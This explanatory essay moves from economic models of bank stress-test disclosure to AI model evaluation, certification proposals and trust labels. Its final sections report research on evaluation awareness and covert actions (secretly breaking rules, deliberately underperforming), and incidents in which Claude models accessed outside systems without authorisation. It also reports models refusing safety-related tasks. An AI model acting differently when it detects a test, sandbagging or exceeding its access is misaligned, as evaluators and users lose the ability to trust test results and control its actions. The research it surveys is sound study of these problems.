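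Publication still has two benefits. Investors who can see a bank's risks charge it more for funds, which discourages its managers from taking those risks. Publication can also help the government act on problems sooner. Goldstein and Sapra give the example of American savings and loan associations in the 1980s, which paid depositors more than they earned on old fixed-rate mortgages. The associations kept the mortgages on their books at the original values, so the losses appeared only gradually. Market prices would have shown the problem much earlier, and the government could have dealt with it at a lower cost.

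Publishing the results also puts pressure on the supervisor, because outsiders can check its work and see whether it acts on bad results. Goldstein and Sapra suggest that this partly explains the success of the 2009 US test. The authorities had said in advance what a bank needed to pass and what would happen if it failed.

They also describe four ways in which publishing the results can do harm. It can stop banks from insuring each other against bad luck, since nobody will insure a bank against a loss that everyone already knows about. It can lead managers who care about the share price to choose loans that pay quickly over more valuable ones that pay later, if investors can see a bank's yearly cash flow but not the loans that produced it. Bad news can start a run. And traders may do less research if an official result is coming, which leaves supervisors with less to learn from market prices.

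Goldstein and Sapra conclude that supervisors should publish results because the benefit to the stability of the whole system outweighs these costs. According to Chicago Booth's *Bank Stress Tests*, they recommend publishing each bank's exposures in detail but keeping the supervisor's models secret, so that banks can't prepare for the test. Secrecy may also lead supervisors to be lenient. Leitner and Williams argue that banks may turn down good investments if they don't know how the supervisor will judge them, and that an easier test can offset this.

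### Passing some weak banks on purpose

Goldstein and Leitner (2018), in *Stress Tests and Information Disclosure*, ask how much a supervisor should reveal about test results if publishing them destroys insurance between banks. In their model, each bank owns an asset whose final value the supervisor can only partly forecast. A bank that ends up with too little cash suffers an extra loss, perhaps because it can't repay a debt or its depositors run. It can avoid this danger by selling the asset to investors for a fixed price equal to what they expect it to be worth, given the test result.

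Suppose ten banks each need €100 million. The supervisor forecasts that four have assets worth €110 million and six have assets worth €90 million.

| What the supervisor publishes | Price that investors offer (€m) | Banks that secure €100m |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98 for every asset | 0 |
| Every forecast | 110 or 90 | 4 |
| A pass for the four strong banks and four weak ones | 100 after a pass, 90 after a fail | 8 |

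The supervisor does best by passing four weak banks. Passing a fifth would lower the average value of the passing group below €100 million, and a pass would no longer help anyone. In better times, with six strong banks and four weak ones, the average would be €102 million without any test, so the supervisor could do no better than publish nothing. Goldstein and Leitner's main result is that a supervisor needs to reveal some information in bad times, but never everything.

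The supervisor also has to choose which weak banks to pass. Goldstein and Leitner rank them by a ratio:

G = chance that the bank falls short without insurance ÷ size of its forecast shortfall

The weakest banks gain most from a pass, but they also lower the average of the passing group most. If the unpredictable part of the asset's value follows a bell curve, the supervisor should pass the banks just below the line. With some other distributions, it should pass the weakest banks and fail the middling ones.

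The result changes if banks know their own condition. Suppose each strong bank has a 20% chance of falling short and would then lose €30 million. It would give up at most €6 million to avoid that risk, so it will sell for €104 million or more. The supervisor can pass one weak bank, which brings the average to €106 million, but passing a second would lower it to about €103 million and the strong banks would refuse to take part. The supervisor therefore has to reveal more than it would if banks didn't know their own condition.

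Half of the passing banks in the table are weak, so the test is extremely lenient. It misleads nobody, though, because investors know the supervisor's rule and pay €100 million for assets that are worth exactly that on average. The model produces leniency without false assurance because it assumes that the supervisor announces the rule beforehand and keeps to it, and that every buyer understands it. CEBS, by contrast, described its 2010 test as severe, and a saver who believed this would have overestimated what a pass was worth.

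### Runs, frozen lending and the backstop

Goldstein and Leitner's basic model does not include public money. The US Treasury promised capital alongside the 2009 test, and *Runs versus Lemons* (Faria-e-Castro, Martinez and Philippon, 2017) examines how such a backstop affects the choice of test.

In this model, banks know whether they are sound, but investors don't. Lenders therefore charge every bank a rate that reflects the average risk, and if that rate is too high, sound banks stop borrowing to make new loans. Economists call this a lemons problem, after a 1970 paper about markets in which buyers can't tell good products from bad ones. A test that exposes weak banks can solve this problem because lenders then trust the rest, but depositors may run on the exposed banks.

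Sound banks never fail the test in the main version with uncertain results. Faria-e-Castro and colleagues think this is realistic, because the problems that supervisors find are almost certainly there and the doubt is about the ones they miss. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, then gives

chance that a passed bank is sound = θ ÷ (θ + (1 − p)(1 − θ))

where θ is the share of sound banks and p is the chance that the test exposes a weak one.

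Suppose 20 of 100 banks are weak and every sound bank passes the stress test. A strict test passes 10% of the weak banks, so 2 of the 82 banks that pass are weak, or 2.4%. A lenient test passes 95% of the weak banks, so 19 of the 99 that pass are weak, or 19%, compared with 20% before any test.

Now suppose that a sound bank can borrow on acceptable terms only if lenders are at least 90% sure it is sound. After the lenient test, lenders are 81% sure that a bank that passed is sound, and lending stays frozen. After the strict test they are 98% sure and lending resumes, but the 18 exposed banks may suffer runs. Exposing 12 would have been enough to restart lending, since 80 of the remaining 88 banks, or 91%, would be sound. Exposing the other six only adds to the risk of runs, so even a government with plenty of money doesn't want the strictest test.

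The government can stop a run by guaranteeing the deposits of an exposed bank. Faria-e-Castro and colleagues assume that raising money by taxation harms the economy by γ times the square of the amount, so the harm grows faster than the bill. The number of banks it is worth guaranteeing, up to the number exposed, is

α* = ω ÷ (2γψ²)

where ω is the benefit of saving one bank and ψ is the expected cost of guaranteeing it. If γ doubles, because the government finds it twice as hard to raise money, it guarantees half as many banks. A government that can afford to protect all 12 exposed banks will be happy to expose them. If it can protect only three, it faces nine runs and may prefer a test that exposes nobody.

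The main prediction is that the more easily a government can raise money, the more revealing a test it chooses. Faria-e-Castro and colleagues also describe a "paradox of fiscal capacity". A poorer government chooses a vaguer test but may still have to guarantee new loans to restart lending, so it can end up spending more on average than a richer one. This happens when governments strongly dislike the worst outcomes and big runs are rare but costly. The paradox is shown by simulation with chosen values, so it is less certain than the main result.

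The model fits the United States in 2009 well. Supervisors could announce large shortfalls because the Treasury had promised to fill them if necessary. In Europe in 2010, each government would have had to rescue its own banks. Faria-e-Castro and colleagues argue that this made a rigorous test dangerous for individual governments, and that the ECB could be tougher in 2014 because Europe by then had common backstops. Zeng and Shapiro (2020), in *Stress Testing and Bank Lending*, reach a similar result with a different model, in which investors learn less from tests when banks are harder to recapitalise.

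Ireland does not fit these models well. The state had guaranteed most of its banks' debts, so it had a lot to lose from a harsh result, but the Irish authorities had already publicly told AIB to raise €7.4 billion, which a government trying to hide a weak bank would not do. Dexia fits even less well, since three governments agreed to guarantee its borrowing within days, and the main danger lay outside the EBA's test. The models describe supervisors who choose how much to reveal of what they can measure, so they explain little about risks that a supervisor never tested.

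### Two kinds of reputation

A supervisor's choices also affect what people expect of it next time. *Information Management in Banking Crises* (Shapiro and Skeie, 2013) studies a regulator's reputation for having money. The regulator deals with two banks in turn, learns whether each is good or bad, and can put in capital, close the bank or do nothing. The public doesn't know the bank's condition or how costly it would be for the regulator to raise money.

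If the regulator does nothing, depositors conclude that the bank is either good, or bad and too expensive to rescue. The chance that it is good is

α ÷ (α + z(1 − α))

where α is the share of good banks and z is the chance that the regulator is short of money. If four banks in five are good and z is 50%, depositors are 89% sure of the bank. If z rises to 90%, they are only 82% sure. Suppose that they run whenever they are less than 85% sure. Then doubts about the government's finances are enough to start a run on a bank that hasn't changed at all. Something like this happened to Bank of Ireland in the autumn of 2010.

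The regulator also has to consider bank managers, who take more risks if they expect a rescue. A regulator with plenty of money may therefore leave a bad bank alone to look tough, while one with little money may pay for a rescue to look rich. Shapiro and Skeie think Ireland's guarantee of its banks was an example of the latter.

Shapiro and Skeie then allow the regulator to run a test that reveals each bank's condition perfectly. When depositors are optimistic, a regulator short of money would rather not test, because a test would force it to rescue bad banks that nobody suspects. When depositors are pessimistic, a test saves money by showing which banks are good, so rich and poor regulators both run one. There is no equilibrium in which only the rich regulator tests. This conflicts somewhat with *Runs versus Lemons*, in which how much the test reveals depends on the regulator's money. Part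 of the reason may be that Shapiro and Skeie's regulator can only reveal everything or nothing.

A supervisor can also have a reputation for telling good banks from bad ones. Shapiro and Skeie describe a model by Alan Morrison and Lucy White in which a supervisor may keep a failing bank open because closing it would make people doubt the other banks the supervisor had approved.

### What one mistaken pass costs the tester

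Bayes' rule shows how quickly a reputation for strictness can disappear. Take the strict and lenient tests from before, and suppose the public is 80% sure that the tester is strict. Harbour Bank passes and then turns out to be weak. The chance that a bank picked at random is weak and passes is 2% with a strict tester (0.2 × 0.10) and 19% with a lenient one (0.2 × 0.95). The public's belief that the tester is strict becomes

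(0.8 × 0.02) ÷ (0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.19) = 0.016 ÷ 0.054 = 30%

The chance that another passed bank is weak equals the chance that a bank is weak and passes, divided by the chance that it passes at all. The chance of passing is 82% with a strict tester and 99% with a lenient one.

Before: (0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.19) ÷ (0.8 × 0.82 + 0.2 × 0.99) = 0.054 ÷ 0.854 = 6%

After: (0.3 × 0.02 + 0.7 × 0.19) ÷ (0.3 × 0.82 + 0.7 × 0.99) = 0.139 ÷ 0.939 = 15%

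The mistake therefore hurts other banks, because depositors are more than twice as worried about them as before. If those depositors would run once the chance that a bank was weak passed 10%, a single mistaken pass could start runs on sound banks. A supervisor that foresees this has a reason to keep quiet about Harbour Bank's condition, as in Morrison and White's model.

The example assumes that weakness always comes to light. In practice a weak bank can survive for years, and even after a bank fails, people may disagree about whether it was already weak when it passed the test. The Commission's defence of the Dexia result mattered because, if events after July 2011 had caused all of Dexia's problems, its failure would have been no evidence of how strict the EBA was.

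It also assumes that the public has seen only one failure and knows nothing else about the tester's record. If the same tester now fails a weak bank, the public's belief that the tester is strict rises from 30% to 88%, because a strict tester fails 18% of all banks and a lenient one fails 1%. Passing sound banks doesn't change this belief, because both testers pass all of them. The size of the rise depends on the invented numbers, but the rise suggests why European supervisors began to regain trust when they reported large shortfalls.

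Finally, the example assumes that the tester stays the same. Europe replaced CEBS with the EBA within six months of the Irish failure, and Ireland hired an American firm to estimate its banks' losses. Both changes gave the public some reason to form a new opinion of the tester.

### The case for revealing less

Leniency does a lot of harm, but a vague test result can still be better policy than strictness when runs are very damaging and the government can't stop them. In a model by Faria-e-Castro and colleagues, a test can restart some lending without causing any runs, but only if the supervisor sometimes fails sound banks.

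Suppose that depositors run only if they are less than 70% sure that a bank is sound. The supervisor divides the 100 banks into two groups of 50. The group that passes has 45 sound banks and 5 weak ones, so lenders are 90% sure that each bank is sound and resume lending. The group that fails has 35 sound banks and 15 weak ones, so its depositors are 70% sure, just enough to keep them from running. However, the 35 sound banks in this group still can't borrow on acceptable terms. Failing this test is only mildly bad news, as CEBS said of failing its own test.

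Whether this is better than exposing 12 banks depends on how much value a run destroys. *Optimal Stress Tests and Liquidation Cost* (Gu, 2020) finds that a supervisor should reveal everything when failing banks can sell their assets cheaply and quickly, and only part of it when forced sales are expensive. If so, we should expect good supervisors in different countries to choose different tests.

*Disclosure of Stress Test Results* (2015), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, gives a different reason for discretion, which is that banks are more truthful with a supervisor that sometimes lets problems pass. The paper predicts that publishing the results is best when the supervisor's own model is fairly inaccurate.

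Schoenholtz and Cecchetti take the opposite view in *If the Fed Puts its Stress Test Results in the Shadows*. In 2020 the Federal Reserve planned to analyze how banks would cope with the Covid-19 pandemic without publishing each bank's results. Schoenholtz and Cecchetti argued that this would weaken the credibility of the Fed's tests, and that anything short of full transparency risked financial instability.

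The models differ largely in how investors interpret a lack of disclosure. In *Runs versus Lemons*, by Faria-e-Castro and colleagues, the government knows no more than investors do about the overall state of the banks, so choosing a vague test reveals nothing about it. They also mention a model by Bouvard, Chaigneau and de Motta in which the government does know more and reveals less in bad times. Investors expect this, and everyone ends up worse off. A supervisor that has published full results every year probably can't stop during a crisis without causing alarm.

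Partial disclosure also only gives weak banks time, which is useful if they then raise capital. European banks raised about €50 billion before the 2011 test, although the prospect of published results pushed them to act quickly. The savings and loan associations kept losing money while their accounts hid the problem.

### Predictions that researchers have checked

The event studies confirm an assumption of all these models, that investors can learn something new from test results. Goldstein and Leitner point out that this evidence is little help in judging the benefits and drawbacks of publishing, because governments often combine publication with other measures. They think the main purpose of publishing the 2009 US results was probably to convince investors that the Treasury's promise of capital was credible.

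Some of the assumptions about public money have more direct evidence. Shapiro and Skeie cite research showing that insurance against a bank's default costs less when its government's budget is in better shape, and that governments with large debts or deficits are less likely to recapitalise their banks. They also cite studies of German banks, which found that banks with more reason to expect a rescue had more bad loans, and that some banks tightened their lending standards after losing government guarantees.

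Only a few episodes support the prediction that a backstop leads to a more revealing test. The United States in 2009 and Europe in 2010 and 2014 all fit, but Faria-e-Castro and colleagues built their model with these cases in mind, so they are weak evidence for it. The model also has only one government, while the 2010 test involved supervisors from 20 countries, some of which had much healthier public finances than others.

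Reputation is harder to measure than money. Bank shares fell after the 2011 European results, as we would expect if investors had lost trust in the testers over Ireland, but the debt crisis was also spreading to Italy and Spain that month.

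## What official AI evaluators now declare, and proposals to certify

The government bodies that test frontier models have been careful not to issue passes, so they can't damage their reputations by issuing a mistaken one. In February 2024, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), then called the AI Safety Institute, wrote that its evaluations are not comprehensive and that "the goal is not to designate any system as 'safe'" (AI Safety Institute, 2024). It gives companies its findings without any warranty that they are accurate, and it takes no responsibility for their decisions to release a model. Its staff wrote in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of its first year, that the science was "too nascent" for evaluations to work as certification.

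The American evaluator, known until late 2026 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has been similarly cautious. In November 2024, its predecessor and AISI published joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, calling the findings preliminary and warning that more time and resources could have broadened them.

### What counts as a good result

Most of AISI's tests measure whether a model can do something dangerous, such as break into a computer network. Unlike a high capital ratio in a bank stress test, a high score is therefore a bad sign, and the reassuring result is a model that fails the tasks. This means a test can be lenient simply because the testers ran it badly. A dangerous model will look harmless if they give it poor tools or too little time.

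Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for the effort to bring out everything a model can do. They try different prompts, train the model further on similar tasks, get around its safeguards and connect it to other software. AISI wrote in its first-year account that it had a long way to go before it could claim to reach the limit of what a determined attacker could get from a model.

AISI also described a plan for testing in stages. It starts with quick automated tests that take a few days. If the results are worrying, staff spend a week or two testing the model by hand, and a further worrying result leads to several weeks of work with outside specialists. This saves a lot of effort, but the later stages only examine models that the quick tests flag. If the quick tests miss two dangerous models in ten, the later stages cannot find those two. AISI listed such misses as an open scientific problem.

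On 1 December 2026 AISI reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into a simulated company network called Zero Energy in every run they completed. The network had no deliberately planted weakness. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the caveats in AISI's report. Nobody was defending the network, one Windows security feature was switched off, and a mistake in the router's settings let the model skip a step AISI had meant to include. But a bigger budget, better tools or human guidance might have made the attacks more effective.

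AISI nevertheless judged overall that the findings "should be read as a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* (2026). Peter Haigh, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. Both explained how far the result reaches, which officials rarely did as plainly when presenting the European bank tests.

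### What a finding of nothing is worth

AISI comes closest to declaring a pass when it reports that it looked for bad behaviour and found none. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. It found "no confirmed instances of research sabotage", where "confirmed" leaves room for suspicious cases that nobody could settle. Two of the models, both versions of Anthropic's Claude, frequently refused safety-related tasks, which leaves less evidence about whether they would sabotage the work if they took part.

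A simple calculation shows how much a clean record can support. If a model sabotages a task with probability p, the chance of seeing no sabotage in n independent runs is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the true rate of sabotage, p, is 1% and the testers do 300 runs, the chance of a clean record is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 300 clean runs are fairly good evidence that the true rate is below 1%, but they cannot rule out a rate of 0.5%. At that rate, a company that used the model for 100,000 tasks would have about 500 cases of sabotage. These estimates assume that the model behaves in real work as it did in the test.

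### Whether any government has called a model safe

Neither the British nor the American government has formally declared a frontier model safe. China comes closer to an official pass, because a company there must complete a security assessment and register a generative AI service with the authorities before offering it to the public. Under technical requirements that a Chinese standards committee published in 2024, at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it is not supposed to answer. Most of the risks listed in the requirements concern content, such as political material, discrimination and breaches of privacy. Registration is therefore evidence that a service avoids forbidden answers, but very little evidence about whether it could help with a cyberattack.

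Official testing can also reassure people when it doesn't result in a pass. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two previously unknown weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. CAISI combined them with an attack that hijacks the AI itself, and the combination worked about half the time. Finding such faults is probably the most useful thing a government tester does for a company. But OpenAI also lists "increasing adoption" among the benefits of the collaboration, and a customer could easily take "tested by the government" to mean "approved by the government".

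### The American order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. Under the order, companies may choose to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", meaning selected organisations that get it early. The order sets no period between that release and the public one. A common summary, that the order gives the government access to new models for 30 days before release, is broader than the text.

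Under the order, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies develop classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. They set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director decides which models cross it. The government can then study those models if their developers agree. The label marks a model as capable enough to worry about, and the procedure has no passing result. This part of the order expressly does not authorise a compulsory licence or clearance before release.

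An earlier draft went further, offering the government 90 days before public release, though still on a voluntary basis, according to CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*. Trump put off signing because he disliked parts of it and worried about competition with China.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director controls both the standard and the decision about who meets it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that government-funded research centres, which don't depend on money from AI companies, do the assessments. There is also no public definition of a covered model and no published test for becoming a trusted partner. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to hand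 over key documents, despite a September agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them.

### Did the White House silence CAISI?

CAISI's reports on individual models were the main public record of American testing. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported that in June 2026, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing them while agencies carried out the order. CAISI kept testing models internally. The article relies on unnamed sources, and the White House's reply did not directly address the instruction.

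Later events support the claim that the centre stopped publishing. In November, the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* found that the centre was no longer publishing its research and that Congress had been asking why since August. The evidence on who gave the instruction is weaker because it still comes from anonymous sources.

By then the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It had no permanent director and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials will soften findings to please the industry. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and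 money. That is possible, but it would not help the public judge a model.

One argument for secrecy is that a detailed account of what a model can attack might help attackers. But secrecy doesn't prevent false assurance. If people know that the government tests models in private and then see those models released, they may assume that the models passed.

### Time, access and independence

Outside evaluators often work under conditions that limit what they can find. The clearest case in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* is SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with Astra before release, so SecureBio cut back its plans, but it got only four. An independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days, according to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted.

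AISI allows roughly four days for the quickest stage of its own testing plan and weeks for the deeper stages. If SecureBio reports that it found no dangerous ability in four days, that finding deserves less weight than the same one after a month, though it could still be correct. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that outside testers often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

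Companies can set such terms because they don't have to give evaluators access. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies have all the bargaining power and that only legal requirements would change this.

Governments can also restrict access. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, citing Politico, reports that the White House asked both companies to withhold their newest models from AISI until American officials had tested them. Anthropic did not give AISI its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, and said only certain American organisations could use it. AISI did test GPT-6 Astra before its release. Which models AISI examines therefore depends on decisions by the US government and the companies, as well as on its own view of which are dangerous.

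There is little agreement on how to test newer AI systems that act on a user's behalf. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies such tests, gave the Associated Press the example of an AI booking a flight. A tester who checks only that the booking is correct will miss any serious mistake the AI made while booking it.

An evaluator's independence is harder to judge than the time it had for testing. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, discloses that free use of companies' products gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them, and that some of its staff have close personal relationships with people who work there. In September Anthropic gave evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture the same kind of access as employees, which should let them see far more than an outside evaluator with four days of access. Accenture has a separate business deal to promote Anthropic's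 products. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety as well as AI, told NPR in partial defence of such ties that people with the necessary expertise will almost inevitably have crossed paths with the companies. He is right, and that is a good reason to publish the connections, as METR did.

### Schemes that would come closer to a certificate

Several laws and proposals would go beyond evaluation. They differ mainly in who does the checking and in what a company gains from passing.

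| Scheme | Who tests | Against what standard | What a pass permits | Effect on liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for high-risk AI | Usually the company itself, sometimes an approved outside body | The AI Act's requirements and related technical standards | Sale in the EU with a CE mark | No general protection |
| California's SB 813 (2025 text) | Private bodies approved by the state | Each body's own approved plan | Use of the certification, which is voluntary | Early versions helped certified developers in lawsuits |
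| California's AB 1405 (2025 text) | Auditors on a state register | Whatever the law behind each audit requires | Nothing by itself | None |
| White House accord | The company and an outside auditor or evaluator | The company's own commitments | Nothing, since no approval is needed | None |
| Hassabis's standards body | A new American body | Tests for cyber, biological and deceptive abilities | Release in the US, once review is compulsory | Not settled |

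The EU's AI Act of 2024 is the only one of these schemes with a formal procedure, called conformity assessment, for declaring that a system meets a legal standard. The procedure covers uses the law treats as high-risk, such as software that sorts job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness. The company must show that its system meets requirements on data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security. For most uses the company checks itself, signs a declaration and adds the CE mark, which also appears on toys and kettles. An outside body must check some biometric systems, unless the company has followed officially recognised technical standards, and products such as medical devices go through their existing checks.

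The same mark can therefore stand for very different amounts of scrutiny. A number follows the mark when an outside body took part in the assessment, but few buyers would know to look for it. The law does address the risk that certificates become outdated. A substantial change to the system requires a new assessment, and certificates from outside bodies expire after four or five years.

None of this amounts to certifying a frontier model. General-purpose models have separate duties under the Act, and NPR notes that the EU recommends outside evaluators for large developers but does not require them. The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026, but lawmakers postponed most of them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A company that passes can still be sued, because meeting safety requirements is not a general defence under new EU product liability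 rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. Under those rules, breaking a safety requirement also helps an injured person prove that a product was defective.

California state senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 came closest to a private certificate with official backing. Under its 2025 text, the attorney general would approve private bodies to certify AI systems, each under its own plan for reducing risk. Supporters of such schemes argue that specialists can update a standard faster than a legislature. But if developers can choose among certifiers, each certifier has a commercial reason to be easy to satisfy. The state would have to notice which certifiers were too lenient and withdraw its approval.

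Early versions also gave a certified developer an advantage in lawsuits over injuries or damaged property. This would make a mistaken certificate more harmful, because a person hurt by the system would have been misled about the risk and would also find it harder to win compensation. The argument for this advantage is that companies need some reason to volunteer for a demanding test.

Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 would create a state register of AI auditors, set rules on their independence and let the public report misconduct. It contains no safety standard for AI systems, so an auditor's registration would not be evidence that any system it had checked was safe.

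California's frontier-model law, SB 53, issues no certificates. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes an approach in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies have powers to check the claims. New York and Illinois have taken similar approaches. The report recommends that California strengthen its evaluation capacity, which suggests that checking is still the weaker half of the approach.

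On 29 September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House. They promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. An auditor could rate a company's safety practices excellent without testing its latest model. In November the Associated Press reported that the administration had not said how it would monitor whether the companies kept these promises.

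In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an AI standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is funded by the American brokerage industry, writes rules for brokers and disciplines those who break them. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, companies would submit their models to the new body up to 30 days before release. Review would be voluntary at first. Once the process had proved itself, review would become a condition of release in the United States, so a pass would work as a licence.

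Three days after Hassabis published his plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, which Treasury secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. NPR, however, took the September accord as a sign that there would be no government regulation for now.

The three former officials and policy specialists who wrote the Council's article support such a body if its designers get the details right. Their main worry about independence is that the companies would pay for their own supervision, as banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage bonds before 2008. They want money from outside the industry to fund the people who define "safe" and "tested", with companies paying only for shared testing equipment. They also argue that a certificate from a single date is inadequate for a system that keeps changing. They list five open questions but do not ask whether approval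 would protect a company in court, which would affect both companies' willingness to join and the consequences of a mistake.

American securities law, under which FINRA operates, forbids brokers to present their registration as official approval of their merits. An AI regulator could impose the same rule. Companies could then say that they had completed a review, but not that the government had found their model safe.

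### Whether a label raises trust in AI

Whether a certificate would mislead people depends on how they respond to it. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 others, chosen to resemble the general population. People reported more trust in AI systems with a label and more willingness to use them. The effect was larger for high-stakes uses, where a mistaken label would do the most harm. In the interviews, labels eased worries about privacy more than worries about how well the system works.

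The participants judged descriptions of AI systems, so the label could raise their trust without any change in the quality of the system. But the researchers did not test whether people would notice a bad system with a good label. They measured what people said about their trust, which may differ from what they would do with their own money or health.

*In Seal We Trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), a later experiment, found a weaker effect. Seals generally did not change how much people trusted an AI system, though trust did rise among participants who trusted the issuing institution. Participants most wanted verification of the system, but they had the most trouble understanding seals based on it. If the result holds outside the laboratory, a seal from a respected public body would raise trust more than one from an unknown company, so a mistake by the public body would mislead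 more people.

Neither study followed a real label over time, but researchers have done this for websites. In 2011 the economist Benjamin Edelman found that sites carrying a well-known privacy seal, TRUSTe, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. He argues that the issuer checked applicants too lightly and that doubtful sites had the most to gain from a seal. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission accused the company behind the seal of skipping its promised yearly rechecks in more than 1,000 cases.

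## AI systems that behaved differently after testing

A website with a privacy seal could go back to its old practices once the check was over. An AI model may also behave differently after a test, even if nobody has changed it, because it may be able to tell a test from real use. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, a pass is weak evidence of how it will treat customers, and repeating the test doesn't strengthen that evidence.

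### Experiments on evaluation awareness

The best-known experiment came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) measured how often models took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. Its 26 evaluations covered more than 180 scenarios, chosen to be unlike anything in the training. OpenAI's o3 took covert actions 13% of the time. After the researchers trained it to reason about written rules against such behaviour before acting, the rate fell to 0.4%. For a smaller model, o4-mini, it fell from 8.7% to 0.3%.

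The improvement looks nearly complete, but Schoen and colleagues could not rule out that part of it came from the models recognising tests. These models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they act, and the steps often included remarks that the situation looked like a test of the model's behaviour. To find out whether the remarks mattered, the researchers removed them from some chains of thought, inserted them into others, and let the model continue. Covert actions became more common without the remarks and less common with them.

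A short calculation shows why this matters for a pass. The rate of misconduct that a tester measures is

measured rate = a × t + (1 − a) × u

where a is the share of tests that the model recognises, t is its rate of misconduct when it recognises one and u is its rate when it doesn't. Suppose that an old model and a new one both misbehave 20% of the time when they don't recognise a test, and never when they do. The old model recognises 10% of tests and the new one 90%. The tester measures 18% for the old model and 2% for the new one, a ninefold improvement. In ordinary use, if neither model suspects a test, both misbehave 20% of the time.

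Testers can try to estimate *a* by reading the chain of thought, but a model may recognise a test without saying so in writing. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites two recent findings. Models that mention evaluation more often also tend to behave more safely, though this is only a correlation. Models that learned about evaluations during training may behave more safely in them without mentioning evaluation.

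The paper also describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to add type hints to Python code during tests but not in real use. Type hints are optional notes about what kind of data a variable holds. When the researchers altered the model's internal state to make it more like its state in real use, it added fewer hints during tests. The experiment shows that a model can behave differently when tested, and that testers may be able to reduce the difference. It can't show how common such behavior is, because this habit was harmless and the researchers had trained it in.

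Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used the same kind of method on six models whose internal workings are open to researchers. A model turns text into long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers gave each model 16 pairs of prompts, one telling it that it was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. The average difference between the activations in each pair gives a direction, v. They could then score any new prompt with

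score = activations · v

where the dot means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the results. A high score means that the activations look more like those for a real user.

The scores separated real conversations from benchmark questions moderately well. At the best layer of each model, a randomly chosen conversation scored higher than a randomly chosen test question more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Some of this difference may reflect style, since school maths problems and trick questions don't read like ordinary chat. However, a random direction did not separate the prompts in the same way.

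The models rarely mentioned being tested. Another AI model rated 3,000 answers from each of them and found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9%. The prompts whose activations looked most like a test were mostly not the ones where a model mentioned a test. When Heidari and colleagues added the direction to the activations of some of the models, mentions of testing became more common. So the internal signal can affect what a model writes, but a tester who relies on the chain of thought will miss most of it. The researchers did not measure whether the models behaved any better in tests, and a model might carry the signal without ever acting on it.

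Investigations into a series of incidents in 2026 also suggest that a model's behavior can stay nearly the same when the evidence about its situation changes.

### Anthropic's reassessment of its own tests

In four cybersecurity exercises, Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' computer systems. The same outside partner had built all four exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents on 30 July 2026 and described them as closer to operational failures than to misconduct. By its account, the models attacked real targets because they mistook them for part of the exercise.

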